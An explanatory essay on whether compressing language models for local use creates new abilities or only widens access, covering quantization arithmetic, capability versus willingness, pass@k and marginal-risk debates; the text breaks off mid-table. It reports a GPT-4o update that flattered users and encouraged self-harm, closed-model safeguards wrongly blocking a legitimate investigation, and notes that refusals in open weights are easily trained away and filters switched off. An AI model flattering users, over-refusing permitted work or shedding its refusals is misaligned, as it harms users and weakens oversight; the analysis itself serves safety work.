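# Does compressing a language model for local use create new capabilities or only make existing ones easier to reach?

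## What does it mean to compress a language model?

Model compression makes a language model smaller, so that it takes less memory and usually less time to run. A large language model is a program that produces text one short piece (a token) at a time, and the strongest ones run on racks of specialized processors in data centers. A compressed version may run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. Engineers mostly use three techniques: quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely; pruning, which removes some of those numbers; and distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

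Most people who compress language models want lower bills, faster answers or privacy. Compression also matters for safety, because some models can help with breaking into computer systems or with steps toward making a weapon, and developers cannot monitor a model that runs on a private machine. This raises the question of whether compression gives a model dangerous abilities it lacked before or only makes its existing ones easier to reach.

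### Weights, precision and memory

A language model consists almost entirely of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. There are usually billions of them. To produce a token, the computer runs the text so far through many layers of arithmetic with these weights, so it needs them in fast memory. If they don't fit, the model either fails to load or runs very slowly while the computer fetches weights from slower storage. For someone running a model at home, memory is usually an obstacle before processor speed is.

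A weight's precision is the number of bits (binary digits) it occupies. Eight bits make a byte, so the memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) applies this formula to a Meta model with 70 billion weights. At 16 bits, a common precision for published models, the weights take 140 GB, more than the 80 GB on an H100, a data-center processor. At 4 bits, they take 35 GB.

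That is still slightly too much for a gaming computer. NVIDIA's most powerful consumer graphics card, the GeForce RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, according to its product page. Reducing a model with 32 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks it from 64 GB to 16 GB, so it fits on the card with room to spare.

Real files are somewhat larger than this estimate. Many people shrink models for home use with *quantize*, a free tool in llama.cpp. According to its documentation, the tool's common "4-bit" format takes a measured 4.89 bits per weight on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

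| Weights | 16 bits (arithmetic) | 4 bits (arithmetic) | Common 4-bit file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 4.9 GB |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | about 20 GB (at 4.89 bits) |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 43.1 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | about 203 GB | 249.1 GB |

Part of the excess comes from scaling factors. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the tool divides the weights into small blocks and stores a factor with each block that scales those values to the right range. The study notes *llama cpp quantization* give a block size of 32 weights for the basic formats. One 16-bit factor per 32 weights adds half a bit to each weight, which matches llama.cpp's measurement of 8.50 bits per weight for its 8-bit format. The rest comes from mixing precisions. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that a user can keep some parts of the model at a higher precision, which reduces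 the error considerably for a slight increase in size.

Running the model also takes working memory. Most of this is normally the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the computer doesn't have to recalculate them. From the dimensions that Harvard Edge lists for the 70-billion-parameter model (80 layers, eight key-value heads, 128 numbers per head), a conversation of 4,096 tokens needs about 1.3 GB, and one of 32,000 tokens needs over 10 GB. (Harvard Edge gives 160 MB for the shorter one, about an eighth of what its dimensions imply.) Quantizing the weights does not shrink the cache. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared compression methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The 4-bit file was 5.4 GB, but the running model occupied 10.5 GB. The uncompressed file was 15.0 GB and the running model occupied 20.4 GB, so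 the working memory was about 5 GB in both cases.

Whether a given model fits therefore depends on how far the user compresses it. A user can go below 4 bits, since llama.cpp offers formats down to about 2 bits per weight. At 3 bits, the 70-billion model would take roughly 26 GB and just fit on the gaming card, but users would have to measure what it had lost.

### Three ways to shrink a model

**Quantization** stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Every weight is rounded to one of a few permitted values, and the better methods are designed to compensate for the rounding errors. The model keeps the same layers and the same number of weights, but the weights are slightly off. During use, the software converts the stored values back to a higher precision before calculating with them. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal,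 Makin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. Post-training quantization is applied to a finished model and needs no further training. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, which often gives better accuracy at very low precision but requires a training run. Nearly everyone who shrinks a downloaded model at home uses post-training quantization. In llama.cpp, quantization takes a single command, and the documentation also links to a web page that can do it without any installation.

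**Pruning** sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of a model, on the theory that many of them contribute little. Unstructured pruning picks out individual weights anywhere in the model. Structured pruning removes entire neurons or layers, which ordinary hardware can exploit more easily. When Von Rad and colleagues set half the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model to zero, the file stayed at 15.0 GB, because a zero stored in 16 bits takes as much room as any other number. Memory use did not fall either. Speed rose from about 41,000 tokens per second to over 71,000, but only when the zeros followed a regular pattern that the processor supports (two in every four weights). Saving memory requires removing the parts outright or storing the result in a special format.

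**Distillation** trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it chose. The student can start as a cut-down copy of the teacher or as a separately trained model. Either way, the result is a newly trained set of weights.

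Quantization and pruning change an existing model (the parent model) with little or no training, while distillation trains a student model on new data. The answer to the larger question depends on this difference, because models acquire abilities through training. Distillation also takes much longer. In measurements by von Rad and colleagues, pruning an 8-billion-parameter model took between 41 seconds and a little over 4 minutes, and quantizing it took 10 to 17 minutes. They estimated that distilling two students half that size took 120 and 140 hours on a cluster with 20,480 GB of GPU memory, equal to that of 256 H100s.

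Quantization and pruning are not always clearly separate from distillation. Several quantization and pruning methods run a small sample of text through the model to estimate which weights matter most, and the choice of sample affects what the compressed model retains. Developers also often train a pruned model briefly to recover lost performance. If that training uses the original model's outputs, it is distillation, and a claim about "pruned models" may then describe the effects of the training rather than the pruning.

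### Open weights and local deployment

Quantizing or pruning a model requires access to its weights, which only the developer has for many of the strongest systems. Users reach these closed models through an app or an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models in the usual sense, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Its examples of open-weight models include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

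Local deployment means running a model on hardware the user controls instead of through a provider. This lets a hospital keep patient records on its own premises and a researcher inspect the model's internals, and the model works without an internet connection. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face, the main public library of models, turned to open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. It did so because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it.

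A provider also takes precautions that nobody takes for a local model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones, which include checking who customers are, monitoring for misuse and enforcing a usage policy. A provider can also filter the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can publish the same filters alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and that it banned and reported accounts. If someone runs a private copy of a model, there is no account to ban, and the developer would probably never learn of the use.

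A provider can also withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites can take down their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removing them as a significant barrier for casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a motivated person who already has the file or knows someone who does.

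These losses follow from the release of the weights, not from compression. A company that runs a full-size open-weight model on its own servers is just as free of the developer's oversight as a hobbyist with a 4-bit copy. Compression reduces the hardware needed to run a model, so more people can run one. The largest models still need a lot of hardware. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits would fill eight 32 GB gaming cards, with almost nothing left for working memory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) places the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting such models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

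### New abilities, or cheaper ones?

One possible answer is that compression adds dangerous abilities. Distillation is the obvious support, since a student model may come out of training able to do things that it could not do before and that no model of its size had done. Even without distillation, rounding or deleting billions of weights disturbs every calculation in the model, and it would be rash to assume that this can only remove abilities. A model small enough to run on almost any computer might also take part in operations that a hosted model cannot, because nobody can cut it off. An attacker would benefit from that even if the model's test scores had dropped.

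The rival answer is that compression only makes existing abilities easier to use. Quantization rounds a model's weights, which adds no knowledge of chemistry or software. On this view, the parent model could already do whatever the quantized copy does, at least as well, and anyone with a big enough machine could already run the parent. The argument is weaker for distillation, because the student may gain abilities, but it gets them from a teacher that already had them, so they are not new to the world. Giving more people access to these abilities may be serious, but it is a different kind of problem from a model that can do something unprecedented.

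The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly about what "new" should mean. Both disagreements have practical consequences, first of all for testing. If compression only makes existing capabilities easier to reach, a developer can measure the original model at full strength, with its safeguards removed, and use the result as an upper limit on the capabilities of every quantized or pruned copy. If compression creates new capabilities, that limit is unreliable and each copy needs its own tests. That would require many tests, since llama.cpp lists 23 quantized formats for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model alone.

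Even if compression only makes existing capabilities easier to reach, the parent model's test results are not enough to assess the compressed model, because compression can affect a model's abilities and its willingness to use them on request differently. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, Von Rad and colleagues found no relationship between how much performance a model kept and how much of its safety score it kept (a rank correlation of −0.04, where 1 would mean that the two always ranked the models in the same order). The safety score combines resistance to manipulation, refusal of harmful requests and avoidance of needless refusals, so it is a weak measure of any one of them. Still, a developer cannot infer from a good exam result that a compressed model refuses what its parent refused. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests of a model's built-in safeguards to cover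 quantization, pruning and distillation as well as deliberate tampering.

The answer also affects release decisions. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by its marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. They consider that risk minimal where the model merely repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Compression may still add marginal risk even if it only makes existing abilities easier to reach, because an ability that requires a data center is hardly cheap or accessible, and compression may be what makes it so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can accumulate over successive releases. Since nobody can recall published weights, a developer has to make this judgment before release and account for compressed versions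 that other people will produce later.

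## What would count as a new capability?

Whether an ability is new depends on what it is compared with, and people who disagree about compressed models often have different comparisons in mind. Suppose a developer publishes a model with 32 billion weights that can find a certain kind of security flaw in software. At 16 bits each, the weights alone take up 64 GB of memory, so users run the model on a server. Then someone quantizes it to a 4-bit file of about 20 GB, and a hobbyist with one gaming graphics card downloads the file and uses it to find a flaw. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether compression created a capability.

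### New to the model, the user or the world

The narrowest comparison is between the compressed copy and its parent. An ability is new to the model if the copy can do something that the parent could not do under equally good conditions. In the example, the ability is not new, since the parent could find the same flaws and probably a few more. The definition doesn't rule out a copy that does better than its parent, so only experiments can settle whether that ever happens. The price of hardware doesn't affect this comparison.

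An ability is new to the user if they could not do it before by any means within reach. The hobbyist had no server but could have rented one, so the ability may not be new to them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) used a rental price of $1.80 an hour for a data-center processor with 80 GB of memory, which is enough to run the parent model. The 4-bit file mostly saves trouble for someone with a bank card and a free afternoon. But someone who can't pay, or who doesn't want a hosting company to have a record of the account, might not find any flaws at all without it.

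*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes potential attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Compression reduces the infrastructure and money a person needs, but it does little for someone who can't tell a real flaw from a false alarm. The same compressed model may therefore give a new ability to a skilled programmer with modest hardware but not to a beginner with an expensive machine.

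An ability is new to the world if nobody could do the thing before. The hobbyist's ability is not new in this sense, because everyone who ran the parent model on a server could already find such flaws. If no earlier system could find them, the parent introduced the ability. Distillation can give a student model an ability that is new to that model but not to the world. The world baseline also leaves out how many people have an ability. An ability that spreads from a hundred organizations to a million people is not new to the world, but its spread may do more harm than some abilities that are.

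### Being able and being willing

Comparing a compressed copy with its parent requires a definition of capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives one of the kind engineers use, in which a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. This keeps lucky answers from counting as a capability. But a model that refuses every question scores zero, so a tester who relied on the score alone would mistake refusal for inability.

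Philosophers have an older account of human abilities, in which someone can swim, roughly, if they would succeed were they to try. The conditional analysis of model abilities adapts this idea to machine learning. On this analysis, a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions, such as a particular prompt and way of sampling its output, under which its attempts reliably succeed across many instances of the task. An output counts as an attempt if that is the best explanation of it.

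A tester can check whether a model is attempting a task by changing the input, though "attempt" here doesn't imply intention. Suppose a model answers 59 when someone asks for 41 plus 18. If it is adding, changing 18 to 19 should change its answer to 60, and rewording the question should leave it at 59. A model that has memorized the answer, or that is following an instruction to print 59 whatever the question, will fail one of these checks, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

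Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as explaining how to attack a computer network. This training makes attempts rare but usually doesn't change how well the model does when it tries, since a prompt that gets past the refusal often produces a competent answer. Such a model has the capability (what it can do when competently prompted and equipped) but a low propensity (what it tends to do when asked). Refusals also tend to be easy to undo with further training. When a little training is enough, this suggests the model already had the ability, because so little training could hardly have taught it the subject.

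Perfect refusal would be a harder case. If no prompt could get a model to attempt a task, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it would be odd to say that it can do the task. One fix is to require that the attempt be practically available to the model, which for a text generator means that it has a reasonable chance of producing one. The problem matters less for models with open weights, because users can retrain them until they comply. A provider's filter is a simpler case because it doesn't change what the model can do, even if it completely prevents the service from helping an attacker.

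If a 4-bit copy answers a question its parent model refused, it has not necessarily gained a capability. The tester has to get both models to attempt the task and compare how well they do. If the parent succeeds too, compression changed only the model's propensity to answer.

### What a failed test proves

A model can also fail a task without refusing it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which a user can bring out by prompting or by adjusting the model's internal signals while it runs, from absent ones, which the model could acquire only through training. An ordinary test doesn't show whether a missing capability is latent or absent.

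In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) trained a model on additional text, and its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, fell by 47% to 25.14. The model often produced the right answer but then kept writing, because the extra training had left out the signal that teaches a model where to stop. When they restored the signal without changing the training text, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the extra training. A compressed model whose score drops sharply might likewise have lost the skill, or only the ability to present an answer in the form that the scoring program expects.

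Failure at an early step can also hide an ability at a later one. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, therefore measures performance on a task unaided, with correct answers to the preceding steps, and with wrong answers to those steps. A model that fails unaided may do well when given the correct answers. This matters for misuse because the user may be able to supply the missing step.

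The machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, in remarks that Zhang quotes, that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, while a failure covers only the prompts, tools and effort that the testers used. Failure after an afternoon of typed questions is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If it still fails after skilled testers have removed its refusals, given it good tools and retrained it on related material, it probably does lack the capability.

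### Counting attempts

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can produce a wrong answer now and a right one later. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with independent attempts the formula is simple. If the model succeeds with probability p each time, it fails with probability 1 − p. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

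pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and putting in a model's average score can be badly misleading. Suppose two models each get 10% of their answers right. One solves every problem one time in ten, so it will solve nearly all of them within 100 attempts. The other solves a tenth of the problems every time and the rest never, so 100 attempts are no better than one. Both have the same pass@1, and the difference shows only when k is large.

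That is why researchers use large k when they want to know what a model can do at all. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training that rewarded correct answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight original was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, though they found that distillation could add some.

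Testing with a large k can count lucky guesses as successes. A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and with an astronomically large k even a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues kept k at realistic values, up to 1,024, and read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a school mathematics set. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, and they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

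Failing all k attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, even when k is large. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Repeated failure on a whole set of problems is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues' model solved none of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition in 128 attempts at each. After training on material chosen to target its weaknesses, it solved 26.67% of them at least once. This suggests that the training added something, although the model may already have been able to solve some of the problems very rarely.

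So what about a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts? On the conditional analysis it tries and almost always fails, so it lacks the ability. But the analysis allows testers to vary how they sample the output, and 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone then has to find the good answer among 2,999 others. For a software flaw, a program can often check each candidate automatically. For a laboratory procedure, each check may cost days of work, and the single success is of little use to a person who can't recognize it. It seems more accurate to credit the ability to the model together with the checker than to the model alone. (Whether compression makes attempts cheap enough to compensate for lost accuracy is a separate question, about costs.)

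*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's success rate on a task. Below the first, which is very low, the task is effectively impossible for the model. Above the second, which is much higher, the model solves it reliably, and between the two, success is unstable. If a change raised a model's success rate from one in a thousand to one in two, a researcher using large k would say the model had gained no new capability, while most users would say it could now do something it couldn't do before. Part of the dispute over "new" and "easier to reach" is therefore about what success rate counts as having an ability, which experiments can't settle.

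### Marginal risk

People deciding whether to release a model care more about how much danger the release would add than about what is new to the model. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea of marginal risk for this purpose, meaning the risk added relative to closed models, older technology or some other baseline. Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defenses could meet it, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete.

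They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers had long had other tools, but considerable for sexualized images of real people made without their consent. Users could adapt open image generators to depict a specific person, and many prominent generators already ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread was not feasible. The low hardware requirement was therefore part of the danger, even though people had been faking such pictures with Photoshop for years. The judgment about software flaws dates from February 2024 and may no longer hold. Zhang notes that Anthropic has since kept a model called Mythos from public release over cybersecurity concerns.

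Whether compression creates a new capability depends on the baseline. The hobbyist's 4-bit copy adds little compared with the parent model on a rented server, but it may add a lot compared with a world without the parent. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline excludes modern AI systems or includes the most dangerous models already available.

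Critics object that many small marginal risks add up. If each of twenty releases raises a risk by 5% over the previous level, each increase looks tolerable, but the risk ends up 2.65 times as high as it began. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope to judge each open-weight release only against earlier ones. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not be excused by the existence of an equally careless one.

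The laboratory comparison is persuasive for some harms and weak for others. Two careless laboratories can cause two separate accidents, so their risks add, but a second copy of instructions that an attacker already has adds almost no risk. Compressed models can contribute to both kinds of harm. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives bad health advice as an example of a harm that probably grows with the number of users. A small model that reaches many more people would add to that harm even if every answer were available elsewhere.

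The best reply to the objection is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how often a harm would occur without any language models, relying heavily on historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. With a fixed baseline, the twenty small increases appear as one large total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

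This answers the arithmetic of the objection, but a fixed baseline can show that the total has become unacceptable without identifying a release that made it so. Holding back the twentieth model would avoid only a small part of the increase. Tse and colleagues also point out that a comparison made on release day doesn't settle how much harm will follow, since later modification can weaken a model's safeguards.

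### A person, a model, tools and a budget

Some would say that the choice between new capabilities and easier access is a false one, because a capability belongs to a whole system and not to the model alone. Finding software flaws, for example, takes a person, a model, some tools, a computer and enough money to keep it running. On this view, a hobbyist with a gaming card and a 4-bit file would form a new system with a new capability, so making the model easier to reach would itself create that capability. *CENTRY* (2026) takes a similar position on risk, which it treats as something that changes with data, computing resources and deployment conditions, not as a fixed property of a model.

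Much of this view is right. Harm comes from people using models, and as the once-in-a-thousand case showed, a lot can depend on whether they have a checker and a budget. The view also allows for abilities that no part has alone. For example, a model and an inexperienced programmer may each be unable to produce working malware on their own, but the programmer may manage it with the model's help.

If capability belongs only to the whole system, then a discount on cloud servers creates new capabilities in the same sense that retraining a model does. This blurs the causes of a change, which matters because different causes call for different responses. A developer can test new weights before publishing them, but can't find out next year's price of graphics cards that way.

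Changing one part of the system at a time separates the causes again. If the same person uses the parent and then the copy, each with all the hardware it needs, any difference in results comes from the weights. For the hobbyist, that difference would probably be a slight loss. If both models are then restricted to the gaming card, the parent will not fit in its memory but the copy will run, so the hobbyist's gain comes entirely from the smaller file.

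## What do quantization and pruning take away?

How much a language model loses when it is compressed depends on the number of bits, the compression method and the task. A compressed model can keep most of its average score while one of its abilities collapses, so a tester needs to know which abilities degrade first as well as the overall loss.

### Rounding four weights

The simplest way to store the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.70 in 4 bits each is to convert them to whole numbers from −7 to 7. (Four bits allow 16 values, but this method leaves one unused to keep the range symmetrical.) The method divides the largest weight, 0.70, by 7 to get a scale of 0.1. It then divides every weight by the scale, which gives 3.1, −1.2, 0.7 and 7, and rounds the results to 3, −1, 1 and 7. The file holds these four whole numbers and the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each whole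 number by the scale and gets 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.7.

The largest weight comes back exactly, and the first two are slightly off. The third is 43% too large, though the difference is only 0.03. No error can be larger than half the scale, so a larger scale allows larger errors. With b bits per weight, the largest whole number is 2^(b−1) − 1, and the scale is the largest weight divided by that number.

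| Bits per weight | Scale | Stored numbers | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 56, −22, 13, 127 | 0.309, −0.121, 0.072, 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 3, −1, 1, 7 | 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 1, −1, 0, 3 | 0.233, −0.233, 0, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0.7 |

Going from 4 bits to 3 saves a quarter of the space but more than doubles the scale. In the example, the second weight nearly doubles and the third rounds to zero. At 2 bits, every weight except the largest rounds to zero.

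One unusually large weight also makes rounding less accurate for every other weight that shares its scale. If the fourth weight were 2.10 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit scale would be 0.3, and the second and third weights would both round to zero. Most tools therefore give each small block of weights its own scale.

### How better methods limit the damage

A model multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so a badly rounded weight adds little error to the sum if its input is usually near zero and a lot if its input is usually large. The better methods therefore run a small sample of text, called calibration text, through the model to see what inputs each layer receives.

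GPTQ, a common quantization method, corrects each rounding error by adjusting weights that it has not rounded yet. Suppose two weights, 0.14 and 0.13, always receive the same input, and the scale is 0.1. Plain rounding stores both as 0.1, so they sum to 0.2 instead of 0.27. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.1, adds the missing 0.04 to the second to make 0.17, and rounds that to 0.2. The sum is now 0.3, which is closer to 0.27. Real inputs are only partly alike, so GPTQ uses the calibration text to work out how much of each error the other weights can offset.

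AWQ instead uses the calibration text to find the weights that matter most and rescales them before rounding, as Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues explain in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026). In the first example, rounding changed a weight from 0.07 to 0.1. If its input is usually large, AWQ can multiply the weight by 4 and divide the input by 4 to compensate. The weight is now 0.28, which rounds to 0.3 and acts like 0.075, so the error falls from 0.03 to 0.005.

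The crudest way to prune is to delete the smallest weights. Pruning half of the four weights this way would remove 0.07 and −0.12. Wanda, a more careful method, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest products. If the input to −0.12 is usually five times as large as the others, Wanda gives that weight a score of 0.60 and keeps it, deleting 0.31 instead. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ compensates for rounding errors.

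These refinements make a large difference. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) deleted half of a model's 7 billion weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 30% when they chose the weights with Wanda and more than a hundredfold when they deleted the smallest ones. The share of weights deleted or the number of bits kept is therefore a poor guide to the damage unless the method is known too.

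### Why almost no new knowledge can enter

None of these methods teaches the model a subject. Plain rounding uses only the parent's weights, so anyone with the parent can calculate the copy exactly, and the copy can't contain information the parent lacks.

The other methods add information from calibration text, but the text is very short. Wang and Bagci used 128 segments of ordinary web text, each 512 tokens long, for a total of 65,536 tokens. A token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the sample holds no more than about 140 kilobytes. By comparison, the common 4-bit file of an 8-billion-weight model is 4.9 GB. The methods use the sample to measure the inputs to the model's layers, not to train the model to predict the text. GPTQ and SparseGPT then set the weights to keep each layer's output close to what the parent's layer would have produced.

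Calibration text can still affect which abilities survive. Von Rad and colleagues pruned the 8-billion-weight Llama model using mathematics and science questions instead of the usual web text. The pruned model then scored 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 36.9% when they used web text. The unpruned parent scored 76.8%, so the new calibration text preserved more of the parent's ability but did not add to it. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models.

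This argument limits what information a compressed copy can contain, but it doesn't limit what the copy can do as strongly. Decrypting a file with a short password also adds almost no information, yet it makes the contents readable. Similarly, a parent model may have latent abilities, and changing its weights could in principle expose one or weaken the training that makes the model refuse. Rounding isn't designed to find such changes, so it would do this only by accident.

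### Which abilities fail first

Wang and Bagci made the most systematic attempt to measure what compression removes. They took eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and damaged them in seven ways. Three were real compression methods (Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ). The other four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting random weights to zero, switching off random neurons, and removing random layers. They tested the models on 16 tasks, such as adding numbers, naming capital cities and answering science questions, and wrote down their main predictions before collecting the data.

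They described the results with a simple formula. If c is the share of its original score that a model keeps on a task, after subtracting what guessing would earn, then

c ≈ exp(−n × h)

Here h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and n is the task's fragility, which doesn't change as the damage increases. If a task with n = 1 keeps half its score, a task with n = 2 keeps a quarter and one with n = 0.5 keeps 71%. More damage lowers every score, but the tasks should fail in the same order.

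Within a model, the same tasks tended to be fragile under any two kinds of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation between the three compression methods and random damage was almost as high, at 0.875. This is surprising because compression methods are selective about what they change, while random damage isn't. It suggests that how fragile each task is depends more on what the model has learned than on how it is damaged.

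Whether a model can still do a task after damage depends partly on how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong one. A model gives each possible answer a probability, and damage shifts these probabilities. The smaller the right answer's lead, the smaller the shift needed to reverse it. Tasks with small leads failed earlier in all eight models. Each extra number in an addition problem also made the task more fragile.

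Damaged models tended to lose rare facts before common ones. Wang and Bagci counted how often each answer appeared in a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of training text, and looked only at questions that the undamaged model had answered correctly. More common answers tended to survive longer, with correlations of 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions. These correlations are moderate, so many individual facts didn't fit the pattern, but it appeared under all seven kinds of damage. When a damaged model named the wrong capital, it usually named a more common one.

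Compressed models that could still pick the right answer from a list often failed to write it, and they failed even sooner when they had to write it in a fixed template. Under moderate damage, 83% of the errors in one demanding format were outputs that broke the template, and 79% of those outputs still contained the right answer. Some of what looks like lost knowledge is therefore a failure to follow the format, and a person reading the output, or a program with less strict parsing, could still recover the answer.

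The shared order has two important exceptions. Under GPTQ, the order of failure in one model barely predicted the order in another (a median correlation of 0.095, against more than 0.92 for Wanda and SparseGPT), although it still resembled the order under random damage to the same model. This comparison covers only six pairs of models. The order also did not hold for long answers. Wang and Bagci tested reasoning, programming, instruction following and the use of software tools in four models. Only 10 of the 16 combinations of task and model (62.5%) kept their place in the order when they switched from noise to Wanda, below the 75% minimum they had set. Multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. They limit their claims to short answers, which leaves out much of what would matter in an attack.

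The finding about rare facts is also in dispute. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compares eleven compression methods and, according to Wang and Bagci, finds that knowledge about obscure people and things survives better than knowledge about famous ones. They reply that the study sorts questions by the popularity of the subject, not the answer, and includes questions the parent model may have got right by guessing. In their own data on capitals, the popularity of the country made no difference once they accounted for the popularity of the capital. Their reply is plausible, but they did not test it on the other study's data.

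Both studies found few outward signs of what compressed models had lost. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* reports that models often remained moderately or highly confident in answers that compression had made wrong. Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, and that the errors were fluent and in the requested form. Someone relying on a compressed model for an unfamiliar subject would have trouble telling which answers to trust.

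### Evidence against a fixed order

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead found no fixed order in which abilities decline. They compressed twelve public models, and later two more, and measured the effect on mathematics, programming and questions that require combining several facts. When they deleted the smallest 30% of the weights, question answering generally suffered least in the Qwen3 models, but in Google's Gemma 3 models it suffered most at the mildest levels of pruning. The size of the loss also varied widely. At 30%, one 32-billion-weight model was almost unharmed at mathematics, while a 27-billion-weight model collapsed.

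The measure was the model's loss, in nats per token, on a reference answer containing a correct solution. Loss rises as the model assigns the text a lower probability. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the typical probability of each correct token falls to 90% of what it was. An increase of 1 nat means it falls to 37%, and 4.6 nats means 1%. A negative change means that the reference answer became more probable.

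The quantization tests used plain rounding with a single scale for each row of weights. At 8 and 6 bits, every model stayed within 0.01 nats of its parent. At 4 bits, most larger models lost a few tenths of a nat or less, though a few models lost between one and two nats. At 3 bits, 12 of the 14 models collapsed.

| Model | Mathematics, 4 bits | Question answering, 4 bits | Mathematics, 3 bits | Question answering, 3 bits |
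|---|---|---|---|---|
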